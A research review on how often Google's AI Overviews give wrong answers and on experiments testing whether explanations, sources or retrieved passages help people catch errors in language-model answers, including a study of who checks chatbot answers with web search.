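Fewer clicks when an overview appears don't show that searchers came away with wrong answers. Suppose someone wants to know when a museum closes. Without an overview, they may have to open the museum's site to find out. With one, they read "5 pm" and stop. The click would have been their way of getting the answer, not a check on an answer they already had. They lose nothing by not clicking if the museum does close at 5 pm, but they may be misled if the overview is out of date. The click data look the same in both cases.

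Even without overviews, around half of all searches ended without a click to an outside site. People may instead read the short description under a result, or see that they should change their query. Opening a page doesn't guarantee a right answer, since the page may be wrong too or the person may misread it.

The satisfaction ratings also can't show whether overviews mislead people. In the SUV experiment, people who had just received a wrong answer still thought the results were reliable, because they had no indication that it was wrong. To find out, researchers would need to know what each person was trying to learn, what they ended up believing and whether it was true. They could use the same extension but also give participants some questions with known answers.

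Fewer clicks matter if the overview is wrong, because a person who opens no source is less likely to notice the error. The potential harm depends on how often overviews are wrong.

### How often AI Overviews are wrong

Three groups of researchers tried to measure this in 2026. In February, Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, ran a test at the request of the *New York Times* that produced the figure most often quoted in the press. Webb (2026) describes the method in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected overviews in March and April for searches that were trending on Google. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September.

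| Audit | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and colleagues | Overviews that failed a general check for factual errors | 6.6% of 861 |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Overviews with a specific bad claim, where doctors had named one to avoid | 22.2% of 2,065 |
| Webb | Overviews that gave the wrong answer to the question | about 9% of 1,609 |
| Xu and colleagues | Claims that a cited page contradicted | 2.7% of 98,020 |
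| Xu and colleagues | Claims that the cited pages did not clearly support, including contradicted ones | 11.0% of 98,020 |

The rates vary so much mainly because they measure different things. Agnoli and colleagues took their questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI collection of health conversations for which doctors wrote marking criteria. The criteria award points for useful content and deduct points for bad content, such as advice to take a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after missing one. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then marked each overview against the criteria. In a test on 3,000 examples that doctors had marked, GPT-4.1 agreed with the doctors slightly better than they agreed with each other.

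Of the overviews that passed the general check, 28% still contained a claim that doctors had specifically warned against. The 22.2% figure applies only to questions for which doctors had foreseen a particular mistake, and amounts to about 458 overviews, or 13% of all those the researchers marked. The true share of overviews with an inaccurate or harmful claim could be higher, because the other questions had no criterion for a particular mistake.

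Missing information was a bigger problem than false information, accounting for 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost. For emergencies, overviews recommended care with the right urgency 94.9% of the time. The questions were much longer than most searches, with a median of 31 words, but the main conclusions held for the shorter ones.

Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of just over 4,000 hard factual questions that OpenAI wrote to test language models. Its software entered each question into Google, took a screenshot of the AI overview and converted it to text. A language model then compared the overview with the reference answer. According to The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a version of the *New York Times* report, each round covered 4,326 searches, and accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, after Google switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini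 3.

In Webb's account, the 91% applies to the 1,609 overviews that Oumi could assess. Oumi kept only those whose citations all pointed to a specific passage that its software could find. Overviews with other kinds of citation may have been more or less accurate. Humans checked only a small sample of the automatic judgements.

Some press reports changed the findings. In the test, 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported by their sources, but Popular Science's article *Study* described nine in ten as correct and reputably sourced. Landymore, in *Analysis Finds That Google’s AI Overviews Are Providing Misinformation at a Scale*, reported that the share of answers with inadequate support rose from 37% under Gemini 2 to 56% under Gemini 3. Both percentages come from a comparison of only 158 questions, and they count correct answers that came with at least one unsupported claim.

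Several outlets also reported that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would make 51 million of those answers wrong, but only if every search produced an overview. If overviews appeared on 42% of searches, as Agarwal and Sen observed, the total would be about 22 million. At the 13.7% that Xu and colleagues found for trending searches, it would be about 7 million. All three estimates also depend on overviews being wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA.

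Google disputes that assumption. Its spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said the Oumi study had "serious holes" and didn't reflect what people search for. Google also objected that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers, and said it prefers a smaller version that its researchers have checked. Webb replies that each Gemini model's scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points.

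This reply only partly answers the objection. Three percentage points is a third of the measured 9% error rate, so mistakes in the reference answers could account for a fair share of the apparent errors. Neither version is a sample of real searches, either. Landymore reports that Google tested Gemini 3, a different product from the overviews, and found incorrect information 28% of the time. Google says overviews do better because they draw on search results.

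Xu and colleagues come closest to answering Google's objection, because they used searches that were trending on Google. They ran 55,393 of these searches over 40 days and got 7,583 overviews. A language model split each overview into claims and compared them with the full text of the cited pages. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they checked. But trending searches aren't typical either, and just over half of these were about sport.

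Their figures also measure whether the cited page supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. A claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't mention it, and a supported claim can be false because the page is wrong. Agnoli and colleagues tested the connection and found that overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate. Neither the 11.0% nor the one-third of claims that Oumi found unsupported is therefore an error rate. The two numbers probably differ partly because Oumi compared claims only with the passages Google had linked to, while Xu and colleagues used the whole page.

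For short factual questions, 9% remains the most direct estimate of how often the answer itself is wrong, though it is probably too high for everyday searches, which tend to be easier. In the field experiment, an overview stopped people from opening any outside site in about 18 of every 100 searches where it appeared. If 9% of the overviews in those 18 searches were wrong, then in one or two of every 100 searches, someone saw a wrong answer and skipped a page they would otherwise have opened. None of these studies recorded how many of those people believed the answer, or whether the page would have corrected it.

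## Explanations, sources and retrieved passages shown beside an answer

A search tool can show an answer alone or with an explanation of why it is right, links to sources, or passages from those sources. Ideally, the extra material would lead people to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Most experiments comparing these aids found that an explanation makes people accept more answers, whether right or wrong.

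### Explanations compared with Wikipedia passages

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, ran an early comparison. They recruited 80 people through Prolific to judge whether claims were true or false. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a collection that people wrote from Wikipedia in order to fool others, and each took at least two sentences of Wikipedia to check. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true, and belonged to one of five groups of 16. The groups saw:

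- the claim alone;
- the claim and the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a retriever ranked as most relevant, at about 188 words each;
- the claim and an explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) that included a verdict;
- the claim and two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false;
- the claim, the ten paragraphs and the explanation with a verdict.

ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same ten paragraphs. Its verdicts were right on 78.0% of the claims, compared with 59.5% without the paragraphs.

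People were right 59% of the time with the claim alone, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. They took an average of 2.53 minutes per claim with the passages and only 1.01 minutes with the explanation. On these averages, the explanation saved a lot of time at no cost. The picture changes when the claims are split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right:

| What participants saw | Accuracy when the verdict was right | Accuracy when the verdict was wrong |
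|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have noticed a difference. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted it.

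Si and colleagues conclude that reading the passages is more reliable, but their figures support this only for the claims that ChatGPT got wrong. Compared with the passages, ChatGPT's explanation raised people's accuracy by 8 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 19 when it was wrong. Passages would therefore give higher overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of explanations were wrong. If 9% were wrong, the rate Webb reported for AI Overviews on short factual questions, people would score five or six points higher with explanations, assuming they behaved the same way. But they would still miss most of the errors. In the experiment itself, people would have done slightly better by copying ChatGPT's verdict every time, which was right about 78% of the time.

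People were also too sure of their wrong judgements, with average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the groups that had help. Passages made people more confident than explanations did, whether their judgements were right or wrong. In *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2024), wrong labels from a language model also misled crowd workers, but the workers reported lower confidence when they made mistakes by relying on the model.

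### Arguing both sides, or showing everything

Showing explanations for both sides was meant to make people think before they accepted a verdict. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the single explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on the rest. Weighting these results by how often ChatGPT was right gives an overall accuracy of about 69%, which is lower than with the single explanation.

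Participants mostly chose the side that seemed stronger. Sometimes both sides gave the same answer, which was a useful clue. For a claim about "the only verified original sled prop" from *Citizen Kane*, ChatGPT wrote that there was more than one sled even when arguing in favour of the claim. But ChatGPT could invent facts to support the wrong side. One false claim ranked Joe Torre third in wins among baseball managers. He is fifth, but ChatGPT's explanation in favour of the claim cited Wikipedia as the source for third place.

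People shown the passages and the explanation together took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read both. Si and colleagues found no significant benefit over passages alone, but with 16 people per group, the study could have missed fairly large differences. This group's weighted accuracy was about 77%, the highest of the five groups, although the sample is too small to rank them.

The researchers also looked at how people recognized that an explanation was wrong. Among those who saw only the explanation, the most common reason for rejecting it (40.7%) was that it contradicted itself. For example, one true claim said that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. When people also saw the passages, 63.5% of their correct rejections relied on the passages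 and only 15.9% on a contradiction.

### What people noticed while using ChatGPT

Kim and colleagues noticed the same two cues, contradictions and sources, when they watched 16 people use ChatGPT before their main experiment. Each person thought aloud while answering three questions: one about general knowledge, one about health or law, and one maths problem. Participants could send as many messages as they liked and open any sources ChatGPT gave, but they couldn't search the web themselves.

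When ChatGPT's first answer was right, participants ultimately agreed with it in 33 of 34 cases. When it was wrong, they still agreed in 9 of 13. They then retried the same questions with a list of suggested prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. In this very small sample, further conversation raised people's confidence more often than it changed their answers.

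Contradictions made participants suspicious. ChatGPT told one participant, in a single reply, that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo and that each city had hosted them twice. Another participant saw it give two different years for Tesla's first car, kept asking, and eventually got the right answer.

Sources also helped participants overcome wrong answers. They did this in 11 cases across the two rounds, and in 7 of those they had checked a source. In one maths problem, a participant had to work out how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and the participant realised this only after looking at the sources.

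### Explanations and links tested separately

In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, each participant answered eight questions. The model's answer was wrong on half of them. Each answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links, both or neither. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and the links came from Perplexity AI, a search engine built on language models. The researchers judged that the links were all real and relevant, and mostly accurate.

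| Shown with the answer | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer | Wanted to follow up on a right answer | Wanted to follow up on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 71.4% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 34.4% | 47.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 12.7% | 25.6% |

An explanation made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. People already agreed often with wrong answers shown without an explanation or sources, because most people get these questions wrong.

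Averaged over the model's right and wrong answers, people were correct 44.5% of the time with the answer alone, 47.7% with an explanation, 52.6% with sources, and 51.5% with both. Explanations would have a better average effect if the model were more accurate. When people already had sources, adding an explanation raised their accuracy by 6.5 points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the model was wrong. Based on these figures, adding an explanation to sources would improve overall accuracy if the model was right more than about 57% of the time.

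When shown only an explanation, people were about equally likely to want a follow-up question whether the answer was right or wrong. With sources, they wanted one more often when the answer was wrong. Some had apparently noticed a conflict between the answer and the source, and 45 participants wrote that they had gone against the model for this reason. People also spent longer on wrong answers with sources (1.39 minutes) than on wrong answers shown alone (0.89 minutes).

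Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with the self-contradicting explanations 69.7% of the time and with the consistent ones 83.3%.

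The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. Even if the whole difference came from the contradictions, seven in ten people still accepted an answer that its own explanation undermined. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions, much as the SUV tool coloured doubtful numbers red. This would not have helped with the nine wrong explanations that were consistent.

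### Three aids for checking answers about a document

People also use language models to pull facts from documents, for instance to fill in a table for a research review, and someone then has to check the results. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, tested three aids for this checking. They recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific and split them into three groups of 54.

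The documents were three news articles about research on threatened animals. For each article, participants saw five answers from a model: where the study took place, what digital technology it used, what threatened the animal, what the main finding was and what the researchers recommended. In an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, the right location was Scotland and the wrong one was Alberta, Canada. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Participants marked each one correct or incorrect with the help of:

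- the whole article as a PDF, which they could search; or
- the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, according to the keyword method BM25; or
- a language model's explanation of the answer, without the article.

| Measure | Whole article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
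| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Trust in the aid itself (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

The estimates follow from the two rows above them, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong. If *a* is the share of right answers that people accepted and *b* the share of wrong ones, then

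0.7*a* + 0.3*b* = share of answers accepted

0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *b*) = share of judgements that were correct

For the explanation group, these shares are 0.865 and 0.808. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.6*b* − 0.3 = 0.057, so *b* is about 0.60.

The differences in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the explanation group caught significantly fewer of the wrong answers than either other group. Its overall accuracy was still similar because most answers were right and its members accepted nearly all of those. At the estimated rates, if half of the answers had been wrong, people with explanations would have been correct 69% of the time, compared with 82% for each of the other groups. If only 5% had been wrong, people with explanations would have been correct 95% of the time, the same as someone who accepted every answer.

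The passages had the opposite drawback, as people who used them rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with about 9% for people with the whole article. Irons and colleagues treat 70% as the appropriate acceptance rate, because 70% of the answers were right, and the passage group fell significantly below it. The group with the whole article came close to it, at 71.5%, but still accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers, so the overall rate is a poor measure of which answers people accepted.

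Most of the difference came from answers that were lists or summaries, such as the threats to an animal. On these, people with the whole article were more accurate than people with explanations. For short answers, such as a place, accuracy did not clearly differ between the aids. Three paragraphs may not cover every item in a list, and Irons and colleagues suggest that people with passages preferred to reject an answer they couldn't fully confirm. They describe this analysis as exploratory.

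People shown explanations trusted them no more than other people trusted the passages or the article, but, oddly, they had more trust in the AI that had produced the answers. The instructions told them that "a different AI" would check each answer, so they may have taken the explanation for a second opinion, though the same model had written both. Or they may have accepted more answers, concluded that the AI must be accurate, and then checked less carefully.

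The analysis left out articles for which participants hadn't opened the aid, and participants who repeatedly failed to open it. The results therefore describe people who looked at the aid, which many everyday users wouldn't do.

### Why a passage might catch an error that an explanation misses

These results suggest that when a model makes a mistake, it will often repeat it in the explanation, which gives people another reason to believe the answer but no new evidence that it is true. A retrieved passage can contradict the model because someone else wrote it, but the person has to read it and work out what it means for the question. Irons and colleagues connect this to older research on automation, in which tools that gather information tend to help people, while tools that also recommend a decision make them more likely to miss errors.

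The experiments support this account less directly than they seem to. Only Si and colleagues used explanations in which the model had made its own mistakes. In the other two experiments, the researchers generated explanations for wrong answers by telling a model to argue for an answer they knew was wrong. In the study by Irons and colleagues, the model could consult the article and sometimes refuted the wrong answer instead. Those refutations should have helped people catch the errors, so explanations that always supported the wrong answer might have misled them more.

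The passages weren't fully independent of the answers either, because Irons and colleagues searched each article using the words of the answer. For "Alberta, Canada", a search of an article about Scotland would find nothing that supported the answer. People may have rejected wrong answers because they saw no support for them, without finding the right answer. They would also reject a right summary for this reason if the search missed the relevant paragraphs, which would fit the under-reliance in this group.

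In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the explanation and the passages depended on the same retrieval. When the ten passages contained all the evidence needed, ChatGPT's verdict was right 80.4% of the time, compared with 67.6% when some was missing. People who read the passages were also less accurate when evidence was missing. On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, they were right 54% of the time, not much better than the 49% for people who saw only the claim. Reading the passages mostly kept people from being misled on these claims, and rarely helped them find the right answer.

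People with passages also never saw ChatGPT's verdict, and that alone could explain why it didn't mislead them. The results for explanations of both sides suggest this too. ChatGPT wrote those explanations, and people had nothing else to read, yet they scored 56% on the same claims. Like the passages, the explanations left the person to decide. So whether the material tells people what to conclude may matter more than who wrote it.

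In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, all participants saw a suggested answer, and those who were also shown passages accepted far fewer wrong answers than those who were also shown explanations. But each explanation came with a verdict from what participants thought was another AI, and the verdict may account for some of the difference. An experiment could test this by giving some people an explanation that sets out the relevant facts without saying whether the answer is correct.

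Kim and colleagues' results on sources are also weaker evidence for the account than the averages suggest. Most participants never opened a link. When the model was wrong, those who opened one were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. The people who opened links may already have been more careful. They were still usually wrong, even though the page they opened was probably accurate. They may not have found the relevant sentence, or may have trusted the model's reading of it more than their own.

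### An experiment in which explanations did not increase over-reliance

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that doesn't fit the others. Its 208 participants each assessed eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict and a percentage for its certainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to reveal two documents the model had used, on the same screen as the verdict.

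One group got no explanation beyond the verdict and the percentage. Another read why the model had reached its verdict, with quotations from the documents. A third read which parts of the documents had made the model more or less certain. Participants then chose whether to use the model's verdict or "do more research".

| Group | Used a right verdict | Used a wrong verdict | Opened both documents |
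|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The differences in how often people used the verdicts were not statistically significant, which doesn't fit well with the idea that explanations do harm by replacing reading. People with explanations read less of the evidence, but they didn't clearly accept more wrong verdicts.

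Warren and colleagues think the position of the evidence explains the result. People could compare an explanation with the documents without leaving the page, and the quotations showed them where to look. One participant wrote that reading the explanations sometimes revealed errors in the AI's logic. Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

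However, the study can't rule out a modest increase in over-reliance. Each group judged about 276 wrong verdicts. Explaining the verdict raised acceptance of these by 4 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from a 4-point decrease to a 12-point increase. Kim and colleagues found an increase of only 4.6 points when they added an explanation to a bare wrong answer, so the two results are compatible. Irons and colleagues found a much larger increase, but the Warren experiment suggests that an effect of that size isn't inevitable.

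The choice participants faced may also matter. Someone who doubted a verdict could ask for more research instead of saying whether the claim was true, while people in the other experiments had to commit to one of two answers. The option to do more research was added because people in early trials who had to decide whether a claim was true tended to read the documents and ignore the AI. The percentages probably helped too, since people used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty.

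People who could see the evidence didn't always weigh it well. The researchers had removed source names so that familiar ones wouldn't sway participants. Some participants complained about this, and others tried to guess a document's reliability from its style and use of statistics. A passage full of figures could therefore persuade people for much the same reason as a fluent explanation.

### Making explanations easier to check

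If explanations are here to stay, it would help to make the wrong ones easier to spot. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing*, propose a way to measure this. A rater judges whether an answer is correct, once without the model's justification and once with it. Their score is

v = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

Each term is the share of judgements that are correct once the rater has the justification. The terms cover right answers that the rater had accepted without the justification (v₁), right answers the rater had rejected (v₂), wrong answers the rater had rejected (v₃) and wrong answers the rater had accepted (v₄). Because the four cases have equal weight, a rater cannot score well by blindly trusting an accurate model. A rater who accepts everything from a model that is right 90% of the time judges 90% of answers correctly but scores only 0.5, the same as guessing.

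Zhu and colleagues used three language models as raters on maths and factual questions. Rewriting a justification in a different style didn't help the raters catch errors, and neither did adding words that matched the model's real level of confidence. Adding information did help. For maths, the researchers pointed out where the answer disagreed with the model's other attempts at the same problem. For factual questions, they added the results of an external fact-check.

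The maths method shows that useful information doesn't have to come from another author. A model may make different mistakes on different attempts, and the disagreement can expose an error that a single explanation would not reveal. People in the studies by Si, Kim and their colleagues noticed similar contradictions, but the maths method looks for them deliberately.

More accurate models tended to get lower scores, mostly because their wrong answers were harder for raters to recognise. Training on people's preferences could have the same effect. In one small open model, the score for wrong answers that raters had initially accepted fell from 0.717 to 0.602 on school maths problems after such training. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made all the justifications more fluent, including the wrong ones. If so, people using newer models may see fewer wrong explanations but find each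 one harder to catch than those GPT-3.5 gave in 2023.

The researchers also tested 19 undergraduates on competition maths to see how well model raters stood in for people. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without the justification and 80.9% with it. They could often work out the answer themselves, so they needed an explanation less than someone looking up an unfamiliar fact would. The improved justifications still need to be tested with people, since the scores that favour them come from model raters.

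## Who checks an answer when web search is one click away

Links beside an answer can expose a mistake only if people open them, and most of Kim and colleagues' participants never did. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied who checks a chatbot's answer when they can look anywhere on the web, and whether checking makes them more accurate.

### A chatbot with a search button

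The researchers recruited participants through Prolific and analysed the results of 199, whose average age was 46. Each participant answered six multiple-choice questions with four options. Every question page had a chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that already displayed an answer and links to sources. Three of the six answers, chosen at random, were right and the other three were wrong. The researchers sampled GPT-4.1's replies to each question until they had a right one and a wrong one, then edited them slightly to give them a similar structure.

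Participants could send the chatbot further messages, which it answered live. A button below the chatbot opened Google's results for the question, without an AI summary. Participants could also use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension logged the address of each page they visited, but not what they read there.

Each participant also got either a neutral or a warm chatbot at random. The warm chatbot gave the same answers, but it began with "Amazing question!", added emojis and ended by offering to explore the topic further.

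The people in this sample probably check more than most. Many others dropped out after the introduction, which the researchers attribute to the browser extension. The researchers also excluded 32 of the 231 people whose data they collected. They removed anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes, as well as anyone who gave nearly identical ratings throughout and used no sources. Some of these people may have been careless, but others may have been users who accept whatever a chatbot says.

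### Questions with misleading search results

The researchers first wanted to use questions that language models with web search had failed in an online comparison called Search Arena. Newer models answered most of those correctly, so the researchers kept one and wrote five similar ones, where sources conflict or match only part of the question's description.

| Question | Answer scored as right | Chatbot's wrong answer |
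|---|---|---|
| Which global investment firm committed $5 billion to an India-focused fund in 2025? | None | BlackRock |
| Which country has the most forest per person? | Suriname | French Guiana |
| When did a country first recognise internet access as a basic human right? | 2009 | 2000 |
| Which non-primates first showed that they recognise themselves in a mirror? | Bottlenose dolphins | Asian elephants |
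| Which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil? | Colombia | Venezuela |
| Which single man-eating animal has killed the most people? | Champawat tigress | Anopheles mosquito |

Some of these answers are debatable. For the internet question, the researchers chose 2009 because France officially recognised access as a basic right that year, but they write in their appendix that Estonia in 2000 would be correct if the question were about the first country to declare access a human right. They also note that a Wikipedia page ranked Venezuela above Colombia. A participant who read a relevant page carefully could therefore still be marked wrong, so accuracy in this study partly measures whether people interpreted the question as the researchers did.

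### How often people were right

Yazan and colleagues analysed the answers with a regression model. In simplified form, it estimates the probability *p* of a right answer as

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −1.21 + 2.06*C* + other terms

*C* is 1 if the chatbot was right and 0 if it was wrong. The other terms cover factors such as trust and the number of pages visited, and they are zero for an average participant who used the neutral chatbot and got a wrong answer from it on the first question. For that person, on a question of typical difficulty, *p* is about 70% when the chatbot was right and 23% when it was wrong.

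These are estimates from the model, not raw averages, and they are imprecise because there were only six questions. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 23% runs from 9% to 47%. The gap between the two figures is much more certain. A right answer from the chatbot multiplied the odds of a right final answer by about eight.

When the chatbot was wrong, a typical participant with the whole web available did about as well as someone guessing among the four options, who would be right 25% of the time. A similar model for agreement implies that participants chose the chatbot's wrong answer about 44% of the time. In roughly the remaining third of cases, they rejected it but chose another wrong option. The researchers had taken those options from misleading search results too, so people who doubted the chatbot could easily come across a different wrong answer.

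The paper concludes that over-reliance and under-reliance both persist when people can check answers. The data support this modest claim, but they can't show whether web search reduced either error, because every participant had it. There was also no group without a chatbot, and participants didn't first answer on their own, so their agreement with the chatbot may overstate their reliance on it. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and others, which used medical questions and included a group without AI. People who used web search alongside the AI agreed with it less blindly and were more accurate, but people with the AI still did worse overall than people without it.

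### Habitual checkers and people who never check

The logs show that most participants visited at least one non-AI page either on all six questions (82 people) or on none (63). Only 54 did so on some. The count seems to include the Google results page, so some of the 82 may have read only the short descriptions there.

On any single question, about 55% of participants visited a non-AI page. If each person had independently had a 55% chance of doing so on every question, only five or six people would have visited one on all six questions, and about two on none. The researchers' model of these visits also showed very large differences between people and none between questions. It puts the chance of a visit at over 99% for someone whose tendency to look is one standard deviation above average, and under 1% for someone one standard deviation below.

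People were no more likely to check an answer when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, so those who checked were not reacting to anything suspicious in the wrong answers.

Many participants seem to have misjudged their own habits. Asked how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking only under certain conditions, 33 said they always checked, and 51 didn't mention checking. But only 54 people varied in whether they visited non-AI pages, so at least 61 of the 115 must have visited them either every time or never, though some of them may have been selective about asking another AI. The researchers, however, see the three groups as matching the logs.

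These results don't show that checking is a fixed trait. All six questions were about obscure facts, and the payment was the same £0.10 for each. Participants rated their familiarity with the topics at 1.7 to 2.3 out of 7. Someone who looked up none of these answers might still look up the right dose of a medicine.

In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) ran a conjoint experiment, in which people judge examples whose features vary systematically. An answer's topic influenced the decision to verify it more than features related to how verifiable it was. People were more likely to verify an answer they doubted and less likely to verify one with highly credible sources, while cues to verify didn't make them more likely to do so. If doubt prompts people to check, a search button will do little for those who don't doubt the answer.

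Participants visited an average of 1.7 non-AI pages per question, or about 2,000 in total, but only about 1% of these visits came from the chatbot's links. People who checked answers mostly ran their own searches, which can be a more independent test than reading pages the chatbot linked to.

### Trust helps or hurts depending on the chatbot

The table gives the main results of three regression models. A positive coefficient means the outcome was more likely, and a coefficient of *b* multiplies the odds of the outcome by e^*b*. The warmth coefficient is the difference between the warm and neutral chatbots. Every other coefficient is the effect of an increase of one standard deviation.

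| | Accuracy when the chatbot was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 0.54* | −0.37* | 0.71* |
| Chatbot literacy | −0.15 | 0.41* | −0.15 |
| Thought the question was hard for the chatbot | −1.55* | 0.91* | −1.87* |
| Visits to other AI sources | 0.53* | 0.11 | −0.16 |
| Visits to non-AI pages | −0.14 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Warm chatbot | 0.66 | −0.29 | 0.72* |

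\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.

People who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. One standard deviation more trust would raise estimated accuracy from 70% to about 80% in the first case and lower it from 23% to about 17% in the second. Since this chatbot was right half the time, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and trust had no clear effect on overall accuracy. As with explanations, the net effect of trust would be better with a more accurate chatbot.

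People with more trust were also less likely to visit non-AI pages or other AI sources, and more likely to send the chatbot another message. The chatbot searched the web again and might have corrected itself, but asking it again is a weaker check than consulting a different source.

Participants filled in the trust scale after all six questions, although the paper treats trust as something they brought with them. The scale asked about chatbots in general, but a person who had just caught this one in a mistake, or had wrongly concluded that a right answer was mistaken, might well have given a lower rating. Either would produce the pattern in the table without trust having caused it. People also rated how hard each question was for the chatbot after they had answered it, so those ratings have the same problem. Someone who had found a page that contradicted the chatbot would naturally think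 the question was hard for it.

The study measured chatbot literacy by asking people how familiar they were with seven terms, such as "hallucination" and "token". People with higher literacy did better when the chatbot was wrong and not clearly worse when it was right. They weren't noticeably more likely to visit other sources. Yazan and colleagues suggest that literacy helps people evaluate what they find, which is consistent with these results, but the study didn't record what people found.

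### Did asking another AI work better than reading web pages?

In one of the paper's main findings, consulting other AI sources predicted higher accuracy, but ordinary web search did not. Across all the answers, the coefficient was 0.20 (p = .008) for visits to AI sources and −0.03 (p = .663) for visits to non-AI pages. The researchers suggest checking with another AI to guard against over-reliance.

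The results don't support that advice very well. Visits to other AI sources had a clear relationship with accuracy when the chatbot was right, but not when it was wrong. A second AI may therefore mostly have reassured people about correct answers, which would reduce under-reliance but wouldn't help them catch errors.

The researchers also compared accuracy between people and within the same person. People who generally visited more AI sources were more accurate (0.29, p < .001), but the same person was no more accurate on questions where they visited more AI sources than usual (0.00, p = .978). People who use several AI tools may therefore be more accurate for reasons other than the visits. The within-person comparison isn't decisive, because it can't detect a benefit for people who visited the same number of AI sources for every question. Settling this would require an experiment that assigns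 some people to consult a second AI and others to read web pages.

The questions also put web pages at a disadvantage, because when sources conflict, reading more pages can expose people to more support for the wrong answer. People may also open more pages when they are struggling, which would hide any benefit of reading. These questions were hard for AI tools too, but the study provides little evidence about ordinary questions, for which the first good page often has the answer.

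Other research also finds that web search is not a dependable check, though for different reasons. Huang and Hong, in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, had 15 people judge ChatGPT's answers with and without web search results. The search results didn't consistently improve their accuracy, but did make them view the answers more favourably. With so few participants, all aged 22 to 27, these findings are only suggestive. *The Decision to Verify* also cites five experiments by Aslett and others, in which searching online about false news stories made people more likely to believe them.

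### Did a warm style make errors more persuasive?

The other main finding is that the chatbot's warmth about doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer (coefficient 0.72, p = .030). For right answers, the increase wasn't statistically significant (0.66, p = .057), and Yazan and colleagues describe the effect as specific to incorrect information.

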